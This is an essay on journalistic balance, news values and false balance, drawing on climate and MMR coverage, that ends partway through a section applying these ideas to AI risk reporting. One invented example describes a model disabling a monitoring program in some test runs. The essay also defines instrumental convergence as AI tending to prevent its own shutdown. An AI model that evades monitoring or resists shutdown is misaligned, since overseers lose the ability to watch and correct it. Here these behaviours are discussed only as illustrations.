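# Balance, novelty and drama in news coverage of AI risk

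## What journalists mean by balance and news value, and what is disputed about AI risk

News coverage of AI risk reports on harms that artificial intelligence already causes, such as discrimination, fraud and privacy violations, and on harms it might cause in the future. Some of it concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some also concerns existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, which many researchers connect with a failure of alignment. Specialists disagree about alignment and existential risk, sometimes wildly. Most people learn of this disagreement from journalists rather than technical papers, and journalists work by habits much older than the subject. Under the norm of balance, a reporter gives the main sides of a dispute comparable space and a fair hearing. News values are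 the qualities, such as novelty, conflict, negativity and famous people, that make editors choose one story over another.

### Where balance comes from

In 1731 Benjamin Franklin, then a printer in Philadelphia, defended his trade by declaring that "both Sides ought equally to have the Advantage of being heard". He also said that printers served any contending writer who paid well, and the sociologist Michael Schudson (2001), in *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, reads this neutrality as a prudent way to avoid responsibility for what appeared in the paper. Once the quarrel with England intensified, printers found it easier to take sides than to stay neutral, and for most of the nineteenth century American papers openly served political parties. As late as the 1890s a Republican paper might describe its own side's rallies as "monster meetings" and leave out the Democratic ones.

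Schudson dates fairness as a moral rule to the 1920s. By then reporters had built an occupation separate from the political parties, but press agents surrounded them; one critic counted nearly a thousand "bureaus of propaganda" in Washington by 1920. American newspaper editors formed a national association in 1922–23 and adopted canons that required news to be free from opinion or bias. The canons set journalists apart from publicists, and such rules also helped editors control junior reporters. Schudson disputes the more familiar explanation, that the telegraph encouraged terse, factual prose and publishers wanted customers from both parties. He argues that the telegraph could at most explain a style, and that Hearst's and Pulitzer's papers, which led in circulation, were stridently partisan. He admits that his own account of newspaper prose around 1900 rests on wide reading without a systematic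 count.

An example from the sociologist Gaye Tuchman (1972), in *A objectividade como ritual estratégico*, the Portuguese translation of her study of American newspaper work, shows how balance helps reporters day to day. A US senator says the Soviet Union has overtaken America in some type of missile. The reporter cannot check this before the paper goes to press, and may never be able to, but can establish that the senator said it. Newsrooms treat "the senator said A" as a fact even when A is false. Printing A alone, though, invites the charge of favouring the senator's party, so the reporter calls the secretary of defence, who denies it. Nobody can verify the denial either, but the article now has two sides and the reader supposedly decides. Tuchman called such procedures strategic rituals because they protect journalists from critics, superiors and libel suits, whether or not anyone learns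 more about the disputed claim.

Sharon Dunwoody, a scholar of science journalism, was more sympathetic. In Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*, she described objectivity and balance as surrogates for truth, since a journalist who cannot tell what is true can at least report claims accurately and include rival ones. Even specialist science writers cover everything from nanotechnology to stem cells, and readers react badly when a reporter says which side is right. In *Let's change how we report truth in science journalism*, Dunwoody (2014) gave the example of an engineering firm announcing solar panels four times as good as the usual ones, where a reporter on deadline has neither the skills nor the time to work through the literature.

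Reporters have a harder time checking claims about AI than claims about solar panels. When a company announces that its new model is safe to release, an outsider usually cannot inspect the model or repeat the tests, and many of the people who could do so work for that company or a competitor. Journalists adopted the norm of faithfully reporting what sources claim partly to defend themselves against publicity, but a norm that requires only this gives a skilled publicist most of what he wants.

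Dunwoody worried that readers misunderstand balance. Reporters who balance a story mean that the truth is somewhere among the views they present, but she reported that audiences tend to conclude that no one knows what is true. Her alternative, weight-of-evidence reporting, keeps the different views and adds how much evidence or expert support each one has. This matters most where balance becomes false balance, which presents two positions as equally supported when the evidence or informed opinion strongly favours one. Critics have long found this fault in climate reporting.

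### What makes a story

Balance governs how a reporter treats a dispute that has already become a story, but many disputes never become one. In *Foreign Correspondence 50 Years Later*, the Norwegian peace researcher Galtung (2020) recalled that two questions led him to study foreign news in the 1960s. He wanted to know how events become news and why there is such a preference for bad news.

The answer that made his name came in a joint paper. Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, compared the world to a radio dial crowded with stations and asked which signals a listener would stop for. Their reasoning gave eight general factors. An event is likelier to become news if

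- it unfolds in the time between two issues of the paper (they called this frequency);
- it is big enough to pass a threshold;
- its meaning is unambiguous;
- it is culturally close or relevant to the audience;
- it fits what people expect or want;
- within those limits, it is rare or surprising;
- it has been in the news already;
- it fills a gap in the day's mix.

They added four factors that they thought were especially strong in the "northwestern corner of the world": elite nations, elite people, stories that can be told through named individuals, and negative consequences.

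Galtung and Ruge proposed that the more of their 12 factors an event satisfies, the more likely it is to make the news. They also proposed that an event weak on one factor has to compensate by being strong on another. They tested parts of the scheme on 1,262 cuttings about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus from four Norwegian newspapers. They derived the factors themselves by reasoning about perception, without observing how editors chose stories.

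Still, the scheme predicts that alignment research will rarely reach the front page on its own, because it takes years, its results are ambiguous and it has no natural protagonist. It should get there mainly when something else compensates, such as a Nobel laureate's involvement or the prospect of extinction. Frequency also helps to explain why news favors bad events, which often happen faster than good ones. A house takes months to build but can burn down in a night, and a model that behaves well all year gives an editor no event to report.

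Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, coded 711 lead stories from the news pages of ten British newspapers in November 2014, using ten news values from their own earlier list. A story could have more than one. Bad news appeared in 442 stories (62%), surprise in 345, entertainment in 332 and good news in 137. They then expanded the list to fifteen, adding exclusivity, striking pictures or sound, and "shareability" on social media, and separating conflict from bad news. They counted only stories that newspapers printed, not those that editors turned down, so the figures cannot show how far the share of bad news in print differs from its share among the stories available to editors.

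The rule of balance is meant to restrain reporters, but it can make a story more dramatic. It calls for two opposed speakers, which creates a conflict, and conflict is a news value. Tuchman also noticed that an accusation is more newsworthy than a denial, so the accusation tends to go at the top of the article and the denial near the end, where fewer people read it.

After an editor chooses a story, the reporter decides how to frame it. Framing means selecting some aspects of a subject so that a particular problem, cause or remedy stands out. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, a reporter can write about a defective product, which suggests a recall, or a careless company, which suggests a lawsuit. The reporter can also present the case as an example of a technology that nobody controls, which suggests slowing down. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans,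 2026) drew on 57 interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It found people contesting frames in three separate debates: how developers make AI, what an AI system is (a tool, or something like a mind), and whether to speed up or slow down AI development. A position in one of these debates does not settle the others.

### Several disputes that look like one

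The same is true of the argument about risk. It contains at least four questions.

The difficulty of alignment is a technical question about whether developers can make very capable systems do what they intend, using techniques they have or will soon have. People who expect superhuman AI soon and people who doubt it are closer on this question than their reputations suggest. A joint article by members of both camps, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), treats alignment as unsolved. The two camps disagree more about how much depends on solving it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) count alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences and want society's resilience at the centre.

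How likely humans are to lose control is a separate question, since a badly aligned system might be too weak, too confined or too easy to switch off to do lasting damage. Estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe vary widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, who puts it at effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has given 10%, 20% and 50% at different times.

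Timing is also disputed. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates claims about the direction in which AI is heading from claims about speed and scale, so a person can accept the first and doubt the second. Capabilities can also advance quickly while their effects lag. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity was, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of human and organisational change will hold it back more than any limit on the models.

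The last dispute is over how to rank a possible catastrophe against harms that are already happening. People who agree that extinction is possible but unlikely may still disagree about this because they differ over what matters most. Some may want newspapers and regulators to deal with fraud and discrimination first, while others may think that even a small chance of losing everything should take priority.

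Sorting people into "for or against AI" hides these differences. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have written glowing essays about what AI will bring and have also signed a warning about extinction, so neither label fits them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both the utopian and the dystopian pictures. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) separates AI safety from AI doom, and a person can take the first seriously while rejecting the second. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

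In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) places narratives about AI on a grid with two axes: whether people feel good or bad about AI, and how powerful and fast-moving they think it is. Her "Hype" and "Doom" narratives are at opposite ends of the first axis but on the same side of the second. A producer who books one guest from each would seem to be following good practice by airing the widest disagreement available, but neither guest would doubt that AI is immensely powerful and advancing fast.

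Morris also gives a real example of different questions being conflated. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by many prominent scientists and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The statement is about priority and gives no probability or date. Morris suggests that some signatories meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time. By her account, headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near.

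### Distortion, and from what

Whether those headlines distorted anything depends on what they are compared with. Distortion here means a systematic gap between coverage and a stated reference point, so a single bad article does not count. Galtung and Ruge used the word more narrowly, for the way each link in the news chain emphasizes whatever made an item newsworthy. They suspected that the combined effect gave readers a false picture of the world, but they did not test this because they had no baseline record of "what really happened".

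Coverage of AI risk could be judged against three baselines. One is expert opinion, under which views should appear in the news in roughly the proportions, and with the confidence, that qualified people hold them. This requires deciding who is qualified. Another is the evidence itself, meaning what tests, incidents and arguments support, regardless of what experts think. For a catastrophe that has not happened, much of that evidence is indirect. The third is the size of the stakes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, and someone who reasons this way will find almost any current level of coverage too low. The obvious objection is that this conclusion depends entirely on a number that looks invented, and that anyone predicting doom could demand front-page coverage on the same grounds. The reply is that people who ignore the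 possibility are also assuming a probability, one very close to zero.

An invented example shows how balance, novelty and drama differ. A company publishes a test in which its model switched off a monitoring program in 6 of 400 runs. Most researchers in the field think the result deserves a follow-up, and about one in ten of them expects AI to escape human control. The six failures disappear when the testers reword a line of the instructions. A reporter writes several versions of the story, each with the same four paragraphs about the test but a different person quoted.

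If the article quotes a researcher who calls the result unsurprising and worth following up, it represents expert opinion well but the evidence poorly. Nobody mentions the rewording, so readers will take 6 in 400 for a settled property of the model.

If a reporter instead quotes an engineer who repeated the test and found that the failures disappeared, the story represents the evidence accurately. But readers will probably conclude, wrongly, that researchers in the field are unconcerned, and they won't learn why anyone would run such a test.

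The reporter might instead call someone from the worried tenth, who explains that a system able to evade monitoring could permanently end human control, and that even a small chance of this justifies the effort. The article then conveys the stakes, but it presents a minority forecast as the view of the field and bases it on six failures that one change of wording removed.

All three quotations are accurate. Quoting only the engineer and the worried researcher would satisfy the balance norm but leave out what most of the field thinks.

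Critics of the press tend to rely on one of these baselines without naming it. Some say the press inflates the risk by giving extinction more space and presenting it with more certainty than expert opinion or the evidence warrants. Others say it plays the risk down, treating it as a curiosity or a squabble when the stakes call for sustained attention. A third group says it repeats what AI companies tell it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, for example, accuses technology leaders of pushing a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only they can keep people safe from it. The complaints can overlap. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk may have selfish reasons for backing calls to slow down, but also warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

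## False balance in climate and vaccine reporting

The best evidence that balance can mislead comes from coverage of two older subjects, the human cause of global warming and the claim that the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Newspapers kept treating both as open questions after specialists had largely stopped doing so. Researchers therefore had a reference point that hardly anyone in the relevant field disputed, which critics of the press seldom have, and they could count the stories that departed from it.

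### When balance is false

Balance is false only when one position has much stronger support than the other, in the evidence or in informed opinion, and the story's space, order and emphasis imply that support is roughly even. Quoting a dissenter does not by itself create that impression. A reporter who quotes a vaccine sceptic and then explains that several large studies found no link has done weight-of-evidence reporting, even if the sceptic got most of the lines.

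The definition applies to particular questions, and most stories contain more than one. An article on climate policy may touch on whether humans are warming the planet, how warm it will get and whether governments should tax carbon. By the early 2000s, scientists nearly all agreed that humans were warming the planet, but their estimates of how warm it would get varied widely. Whether to tax carbon depends partly on what people value. A reporter could properly balance the arguments over the tax and still state as fact that humans are warming the planet.

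A story can be falsely balanced without containing a factual error. In 1995 the Washington Post quoted Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist at a London forecasting company, predicting that the man-made greenhouse theory would probably go down as the century's biggest scientific gaffe. The quotation was accurate, but Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, gave the article as an example of balance misleading readers, because it presented his view as one side of an open scientific question.

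Reporters can produce false balance without favouring either side. Boykoff and Boykoff wrote about informational bias rather than political bias, meaning the gap between coverage and scientific consensus that ordinary professional habits produce. False balance is one form of it. Reporters with no opinion on the subject may be especially prone to it, since they have the least reason to depart from routine. A newspaper that campaigns against a vaccine and quotes nobody in its defence also distorts the evidence, but it isn't attempting balance.

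Balanced coverage is appropriate when many people who know the evidence still disagree about it or about what to do. It is harder to judge when hardly anyone has examined a claim yet. In *Sticking with the truth* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2013), Curtis Brainard described a Finnish researcher who endured months of ridicule from colleagues while trying to establish that a flu vaccine, Pandemrix, was linked to narcolepsy in children. Other studies later confirmed the link. A reporter who had given comparable space to the researcher and the critics at the outset would have looked guilty of false balance. Lopsided expert opinion is good grounds for lopsided coverage when the experts have reached it by testing the claim, but much weaker grounds when they have merely found the claim unlikely.

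### Climate coverage from 1988 to 2002

Boykoff and Boykoff searched for "global warming" in four leading American newspapers: the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post. They started from 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen testified to Congress about human-caused warming and a drought hit North America. They left out opinion pieces, letters and the style, property and sports pages, then sampled 636 of the remaining 3,543 news articles. In a trial run, they coded separately and agreed 93% of the time.

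Of the sampled articles, 340 dealt with the cause of warming. They sorted these into four groups:

- 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it;
- 35.29% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution;
- 6.18% presented both but emphasized doubt about the human contribution;
- 5.88% presented only the human contribution.

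Boykoff and Boykoff judged the 35% closest to what scientists were saying. The balanced group contains 179 articles, which is a majority of the articles that discussed the cause of warming but only a little over a quarter of all those sampled. Boykoff and Boykoff call it the majority of coverage, which is too strong, because nearly half of the sampled articles did not raise the cause.

False balance in climate reporting became common in 1990. In 1988 and 1989 most of the articles emphasized the human contribution to warming, and the gap between press coverage and scientists' views was not statistically significant. From 1990 onwards it was significant every year. Scientists had not lost confidence, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its first report in August 1990. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change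 to politics. President George H. W. Bush had promised during his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect, but his administration then resisted binding emissions cuts. A small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople became regular sources. Government officials, who often relied on those sceptics, overtook scientists as the people reporters cited most.

Using the IPCC as the yardstick needs some care because the panel grew more confident during these years. It made its judgement that humans had a "discernible" effect on the climate in its mid-1990s assessment. A balanced article from 1991 therefore misstated the science less than an identical one from 2001, but the coding treats them the same.

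A more serious objection concerns the other half of the study, in which Boykoff and Boykoff coded 367 articles on what to do about warming. They found that 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to a range of responses from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory, 11.17% favoured caution, and 10.63% favoured immediate, mandatory action. They count the balanced majority as biased too because, they argue, scientists generally agreed that mandatory action was necessary. They cite a declaration that followed a review of the IPCC's first report by more than 700 scientists in 1990, and the climate treaty that 160 countries signed in 1992.

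Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepted that the study had found significant problems in how journalists described the science, but correctly complained that it conflated this with the question of what ought to be done. Climate scientists can say what will probably happen if emissions continue, but they have no special authority on whether a government should respond with a mandate, a tax or a voluntary scheme, and signing a treaty is a political decision. The 78% figure should therefore not count as evidence of false balance.

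The scientific and policy questions are still connected, because politicians who opposed mandatory emissions cuts often argued that the science was too uncertain to justify them. A reporter who repeats that argument without comment passes on a false claim about the evidence as part of a legitimate policy debate. The reporter's mistake is leaving the claim uncorrected, since correcting it would not require taking a side on the cuts.

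### The retreat in print

Scholars cited the 2004 study 808 times between 2016 and early 2021, often as evidence that climate coverage was still falsely balanced. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (2021), McAllister, Daly and colleagues, including Maxwell Boykoff, checked whether it was.

They searched 17 newspapers in Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States from 2005 to 2019 for "global warming" or "climate change" and got 246,320 articles. They read 4,856 of these, and two people coded each one independently. They found no view on the cause of climate change in 2,194, which left 2,662.

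| | Boykoff and Boykoff | McAllister and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1988–2002 | 2005–2019 |
| Newspapers | 4, all American | 17, in five countries |
| Items | news only | news, editorials, letters and other items |
| Articles on the cause of warming | 340 | 2,662 |
| Human cause only | 5.88% | 0.1% |
| Human cause emphasized | 35.29% | 90.0% |
| Balanced | 52.65% | 5.6% |
| Human cause doubted or denied | 6.18% | 4.2% |

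The columns are not strictly comparable, because including letters and editorials, which mostly argue for one side, would lower the balanced share even if reporters had changed nothing. The later coders also accepted a good deal as accurate, including a New York Times item on Senator Barbara Boxer's plans for a cap-and-trade bill that takes the human cause for granted. Still, differences of method seem unlikely to explain a fall from more than half to about one in eighteen. Balanced articles were also rare in the two papers that appear in both samples, making up 6.9% of New York Times articles and 3.9% of Washington Post articles in the later period. McAllister and colleagues conclude that blanket statements about the continued dominance of balanced climate coverage should be retired.

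They treat the causes of the change as outside their study. False balance may have declined partly because the consensus became easier to state. Several studies put the share of relevant experts who accept a human contribution to climate change at 97%, and a reporter on deadline can fit that number in a sentence. But three of the four studies that McAllister and colleagues cite for it date from 2010 or later. Earlier work by Boykoff found that coverage in American papers still differed from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, and that the gap narrowed in 2005 and 2006. He found no significant gap in British papers in any of those years. The 97% figure could have helped keep false balance down, but it came too late to have started the decline.

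A change in reporters' habits fits the timing better. McAllister and colleagues cite research on coverage in 2011 and 2012 which found that reporting was becoming more interpretive. Journalists still quoted contrarians but dismissed their views in the surrounding text.

Some researchers find that outright denial of the human cause of warming has given way to doubt about how bad the effects will be and to arguments against particular policies. If so, some of the improvement reflects a change of subject, and a study that codes only statements about the cause of warming would miss any distortion in claims about effects or policies. McAllister and colleagues raise this caution about their own result. They also cite an analysis of three American newspapers in which press releases opposing climate action got about twice the coverage of releases calling for it.

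False balance remained most common in a few right-leaning papers. Balanced articles made up 9.2% of the total in Canada's National Post, 8.8% in Britain's Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday, and 15.4% in Australia's Daily Telegraph and Sunday Telegraph. The Australian figure is about eight articles out of 52, and the differences in overall accuracy between these papers and the rest are significant only at the lenient 90% level. In the Canadian and British papers, outright denial was far more common than balance, at 20.0% and 18.8%. The remaining problem there was mostly political slant, which teaching journalists to use balance properly would do little to change.

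Accuracy was lowest in 2010, at 81.8%, after the Copenhagen climate summit and the release of hacked emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. The share of balanced articles rose to 9.6% that year, and the share of denial articles rose to 8.6%. In 2015, before the Paris Agreement, 96.3% of articles were accurate.

### Who gets mentioned

Counting statements in newspapers doesn't show who becomes famous. In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians with the 386 most-cited climate scientists. They took the contrarians from speaker lists for conferences run by the Heartland Institute, an American group that disputes the climate consensus, from a contrarian report's lead authors, and from profiles on DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation.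 They searched for all 772 names in about 100,000 online and print articles, mostly in English, from 2000 to October 2016.

The contrarians appeared in 26,072 articles, 49% more than the scientists, who appeared in 17,530. In 30 mainstream outlets, the contrarians appeared in 2,482 articles and the scientists in 2,463. Most of the overall difference came from blogs and smaller sites.

Many of the contrarians were politicians or business people, so Petersen and colleagues also compared the 224 who had published any climate research with the 224 most-cited scientists. The scientists now led by 38% in the mainstream outlets, with 2,235 articles to 1,619. That lead looks small given that they had nearly four times as many publications and 7.6 times as many citations.

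The study's design makes it hard to read the near-tie in the mainstream press purely as false balance, though Petersen and colleagues suggest that it may reflect journalists seeking balance. They chose the contrarians largely from lists of people known for speaking out in public and the scientists by their citations, so the contrarians started with more publicity and the scientists with more scholarship. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020), in *Addendum*, acknowledge that merely showing this would be "tautological given our group selection criteria". They rely instead on the ratio of media articles to publications, which averaged 15.4 for the contrarians and about 1 for the scientists. But a reporter looking for a contrarian has a few hundred people to call, while one looking for a climate scientist has tens of thousands, so each contrarian will appear more often even if contrarians as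 a whole get little space.

The other difficulty is that visibility here means any mention of a name, so an article that refutes a contrarian's argument counts the same as one that endorses it. If reporters did move towards quoting contrarians to dismiss them, contrarians could stay visible for years after falsely balanced stories had become rare. The researchers also read 2,256 articles from six large outlets in full, and only about 7% mentioned or quoted members of both groups (12% in the Wall Street Journal). The true share of two-sided articles may be higher, since a reporter may have balanced a listed contrarian with a scientist outside the 386. Even so, the figure gives little support to the idea that two-sided articles were the norm by then.

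### The MMR story

In late February 1998 The Lancet, a leading medical journal, published a small study by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. According to *Journalists and jabs* (Speers and Lewis, 2004), the study's evidence concerned the measles virus, and the link to the vaccine was speculation. At a press conference Wakefield went further and recommended that children have three separate injections, about a year apart. None of his co-authors endorsed this. Nobody had tested the alternative, and the gaps between injections would have left children exposed to infection for longer.

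According to CJR, science and health reporters handled most of the early coverage and kept the claim in proportion. The scare grew in 2001, partly through Wakefield's own efforts and partly because Prime Minister Tony Blair would not say whether his baby son Leo had had the vaccine. In February 2002, the BBC programme Panorama raised doubts about MMR based on a new paper that Wakefield had co-authored in a small journal, and a week later the media reported outbreaks of measles.

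Speers and Lewis collected every MMR story from 28 January to 15 September 2002 in nine national newspapers, two evening television bulletins and the BBC radio programme Today. They found 521 stories, and 57% appeared in the first month. Science or medical correspondents wrote only 20%. General news correspondents presented every MMR story on Today.

About 70% of the stories mentioned the supposed link between MMR and autism. Only a quarter named Wakefield, so most people weren't told about him or the research behind the claim. The idea of separate injections appeared in 58%, but reporters almost never added that these were untested. Only 11% mentioned that 90 countries used the vaccine and regarded it as safe, which was one of the health department's main arguments. Television did better than the rest, with half of its reports referring to evidence that MMR was safe, compared with 32% in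 the broadsheet newspapers.

Few medical experts would take Wakefield's side, so reporters used parents to make the story two-sided. Of the parents they quoted, 67% opposed the vaccine, 13% supported it and 20% were undecided or unclear, although about 84% of British parents were having their children vaccinated at the time. The coverage thus set doctors citing population statistics against parents talking about their own children. Parents can say with authority what happened to their child after an injection, but finding out whether the injection caused it requires studies that compare large numbers of children. In a two-minute item, though, the doctor and the parent seem to be answering the same question.

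This was worse than ordinary false balance, since anti-vaccine parents outnumbered pro-vaccine parents five to one in the coverage, although most parents in the country vaccinated their children. The news values described in the previous section explain much of the tilt. A possible danger is more newsworthy than the absence of one, and the Blairs gave reporters an elite family with a secret. Speers and Lewis add that the British press had recently been through the mad cow disease crisis, in which ministers wrongly insisted that beef was safe. Reporters therefore had a ready-made plot about a lone scientist and an untrustworthy establishment.

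A few reports stated the weight of evidence. On 1 February, for example, BBC News contrasted a vast array of medical experts in Britain and abroad with Wakefield and a vocal minority of parents. Such reports seem to have made little impression. In street surveys that Speers and Lewis commissioned, the share of people who thought the evidence was equal on both sides rose from 39% in April to 53% in October. Dixon and Clarke later produced a similar effect in an experiment, described in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013).

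*Questions of Accuracy and Balance*, a 2008 conference abstract by Christopher Clarke of Cornell University, describes a study of elite British and American newspapers from 1998 to 2006. CJR reports that 60% of the British articles on vaccines and autism were balanced, compared with 49% of the American ones. The rest gave only one view, with the British articles more likely to favour the link and the American ones more likely to reject it.

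Clarke's figures are close to the 53% for climate, but his definition of balance is looser. He counted an article as balanced if it mentioned both positions or neither. That would include a passing reference with no view attached, and an article that gave both views and then said which had the evidence. The 60% and 49% are therefore upper limits on false balance. The comparison between the countries is more useful. American papers covered the same man's claims, and had a vocal movement of worried parents and a congressman holding hearings, yet 41% of their stories tried to some degree to rebut the link. Balance was common in both countries, but the British press was more willing to abandon it in favour of the scare.

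In 2004 the reporter Brian Deer began publishing investigations into Wakefield's conduct, including undisclosed conflicts of interest. Wakefield had received legal aid money to look for the link while he was preparing the paper. That year most of his co-authors distanced themselves from the paper's interpretation. In 2010 the General Medical Council took away his licence and The Lancet retracted the paper, twelve years after publishing it. The British Medical Journal then accused him of an "elaborate fraud".

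British uptake of the MMR vaccine fell from a high of 92% to below 80% by early 2003. *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks*, a review of the English experience, reports a steep rise in measles in 2013 that researchers put down to adolescents who had missed the vaccine between 1998 and 2003. It is harder to tell how much of the fall in uptake the press caused. The same review describes a statistically significant drop in the area served by one Welsh newspaper that ran a three-month campaign against MMR, but that paper was not trying to give balanced coverage.

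### The BBC reviews itself

The BBC has a legal duty to be impartial, so its editors could hardly fix false balance by telling reporters to stop hearing both sides. In 2010 the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, asked Steve Jones, emeritus professor of genetics at University College London, to review the BBC's science coverage. Researchers at Imperial College London analysed a sample of programmes to accompany his review. The Trust published the *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* in 2011.

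Jones thought the coverage was good overall and better than that of other broadcasters. His main criticism was that an "over-rigid" application of the impartiality guidelines led programme makers to give "undue attention to marginal opinion". He cited past coverage of MMR and more recent coverage of genetically modified crops and climate change. According to Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC's coverage*, he objected to reports that made the existence of climate change sound like a question with two equally valid points of view.

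The BBC's 2010 guidelines already asked for "due weight", meaning that the space a view gets should depend on its support, and Jones wanted programme makers to apply this to science. The Trust agreed that programme makers should distinguish well-established fact from opinion, make the distinction clear to the audience, and avoid a false balance between the two. It added that this did not mean excluding critics or sparing research from scrutiny. BBC managers accepted the recommendations, but noted that some science stories call for a debate, sometimes with non-experts. They agreed to appoint a science editor for BBC News, set up a science forum across the corporation, and run training and seminars with scientists.

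Giving views due weight still requires someone to judge how much support each one has, and an editor who cannot assess the research must choose an expert to ask. That was easy enough on climate and MMR. The rule helps least on new subjects, where much of the work is finding out who counts as an expert.

It also did not change practice quickly. In March 2014, Jones complained that BBC News had not acted on his findings and was still making the same mistakes (Ponsford 2014, *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management*).

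The Imperial researchers' findings got less attention. They sampled four alternate weeks in the summers of 2009 and 2010 and found no significant factual errors. But three quarters of the broadcast news items about research covered work that the institution had announced in a press release, and only a minority of the coverage included any cautionary comment about scientific claims. News items by science correspondents were the least likely to include one. In openDemocracy's *In search of nuance*, a member of the research team pointed out that press coverage of the review had concentrated on false balance. Reliance on press releases lacked the conflict that climate sceptics brought to the story about false balance.

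### What the two cases shared

In both cases researchers could measure the consensus. Climate had the IPCC's assessments and later the surveys that found 97% agreement. For MMR, several epidemiological studies found no link to autism, and the Institute of Medicine in the United States rejected a link after reviewing the evidence in 2001 and 2004. False balance by definition requires a known weight of evidence, because otherwise nobody can show that a balanced story misrepresents it. Without that, the charge is only a complaint that the other side got a hearing. Any claim that coverage of AI risk is falsely balanced must therefore establish where the weight of evidence lies before the other conditions matter.

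In both cases the dissenters were also easy to find, so they could give reporters the other side without having to win the argument. The climate dissenters were organised. In 1998 the New York Times reported on a leaked draft plan by industry opponents of climate action, who had met at the American Petroleum Institute. They proposed to recruit sympathetic scientists, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on media work. One of their measures of success would have been the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science, which is roughly what Boykoff and Boykoff counted as bias. The MMR dissent was smaller and more personal, but Wakefield employed a public relations firm, Bell Pottinger, and a parents' group called Jabs could supply reporters with families to interview.

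The evidence on generalist reporters is uneven, but for MMR it is good. Specialists kept the claim in proportion at first, and people who were not science or medical correspondents wrote four fifths of the stories in the 2002 surge. In *False Balance in Public Health Reporting*, Thomas, Tandoc and Hinnant analysed 200 articles about the American politician Michele Bachmann's false claim that the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) causes mental retardation. About half corrected her, and here too health reporters tended to do better than others, at both giving accurate information and presenting opposing views.

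For climate, the claim that specialist reporters produce less false balance is mostly inferred. Boykoff and Boykoff did not record who wrote the articles they coded, and left journalists' background and training to future research. They do cite earlier research which found that government officials had overtaken scientists as the most cited sources in 1989 and 1990, as one would expect if coverage were moving from science reporters to political ones. Specialist reporting also has limits. Science correspondents are less likely to put a crank on air opposite a scientist, but the BBC study suggests they are also less likely to ask whether a scientist's press release overstates the result.

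## Whether balanced reporting of AI risk is false balance

Critics of AI coverage make the charge of false balance in both directions. Some say that reporters dignify a doomsday fringe by seating it next to serious scientists. Others say that reporters take a worry common among researchers and set a flat dismissal against it, which leaves readers thinking the field is evenly split. Whichever way it points, the charge needs four premises:

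1. there is an identifiable group of experts on the question;
2. those experts lean strongly one way;
3. coverage gives the minority about as much weight as the majority;
4. the space a view gets should follow expert opinion.

In the climate coverage of the 1990s, all four conditions held for the question of whether humans were warming the planet. They have to hold for the same question, and arguments about AI often mix different questions. Most researchers may well reject the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. That would be a good reason to object to a programme that presents this claim as half of the debate, but not to an article on whether companies can control their models.

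### Who the experts are

No profession is as obviously qualified to judge AI risk as climate scientists are to judge climate change. People who build AI systems know how the systems work, but many of them have never studied whether a very capable system could escape control. Of the 111 respondents in Field's survey, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to adopt some of the same intermediate ones, such as preventing a shutdown. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, and quotes Roman Yampolskiy's remark that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

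Choosing a narrower group changes the answer. Field asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. There were only about ten safety researchers, however, and most had come through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Safety researchers know the arguments well, but people tend to enter the field because they already think the risk is serious. Field also found only a weak link between knowing the concepts and taking the risk seriously (a correlation of −0.23 for instrumental convergence), and it may exist because worried people read more about the subject.

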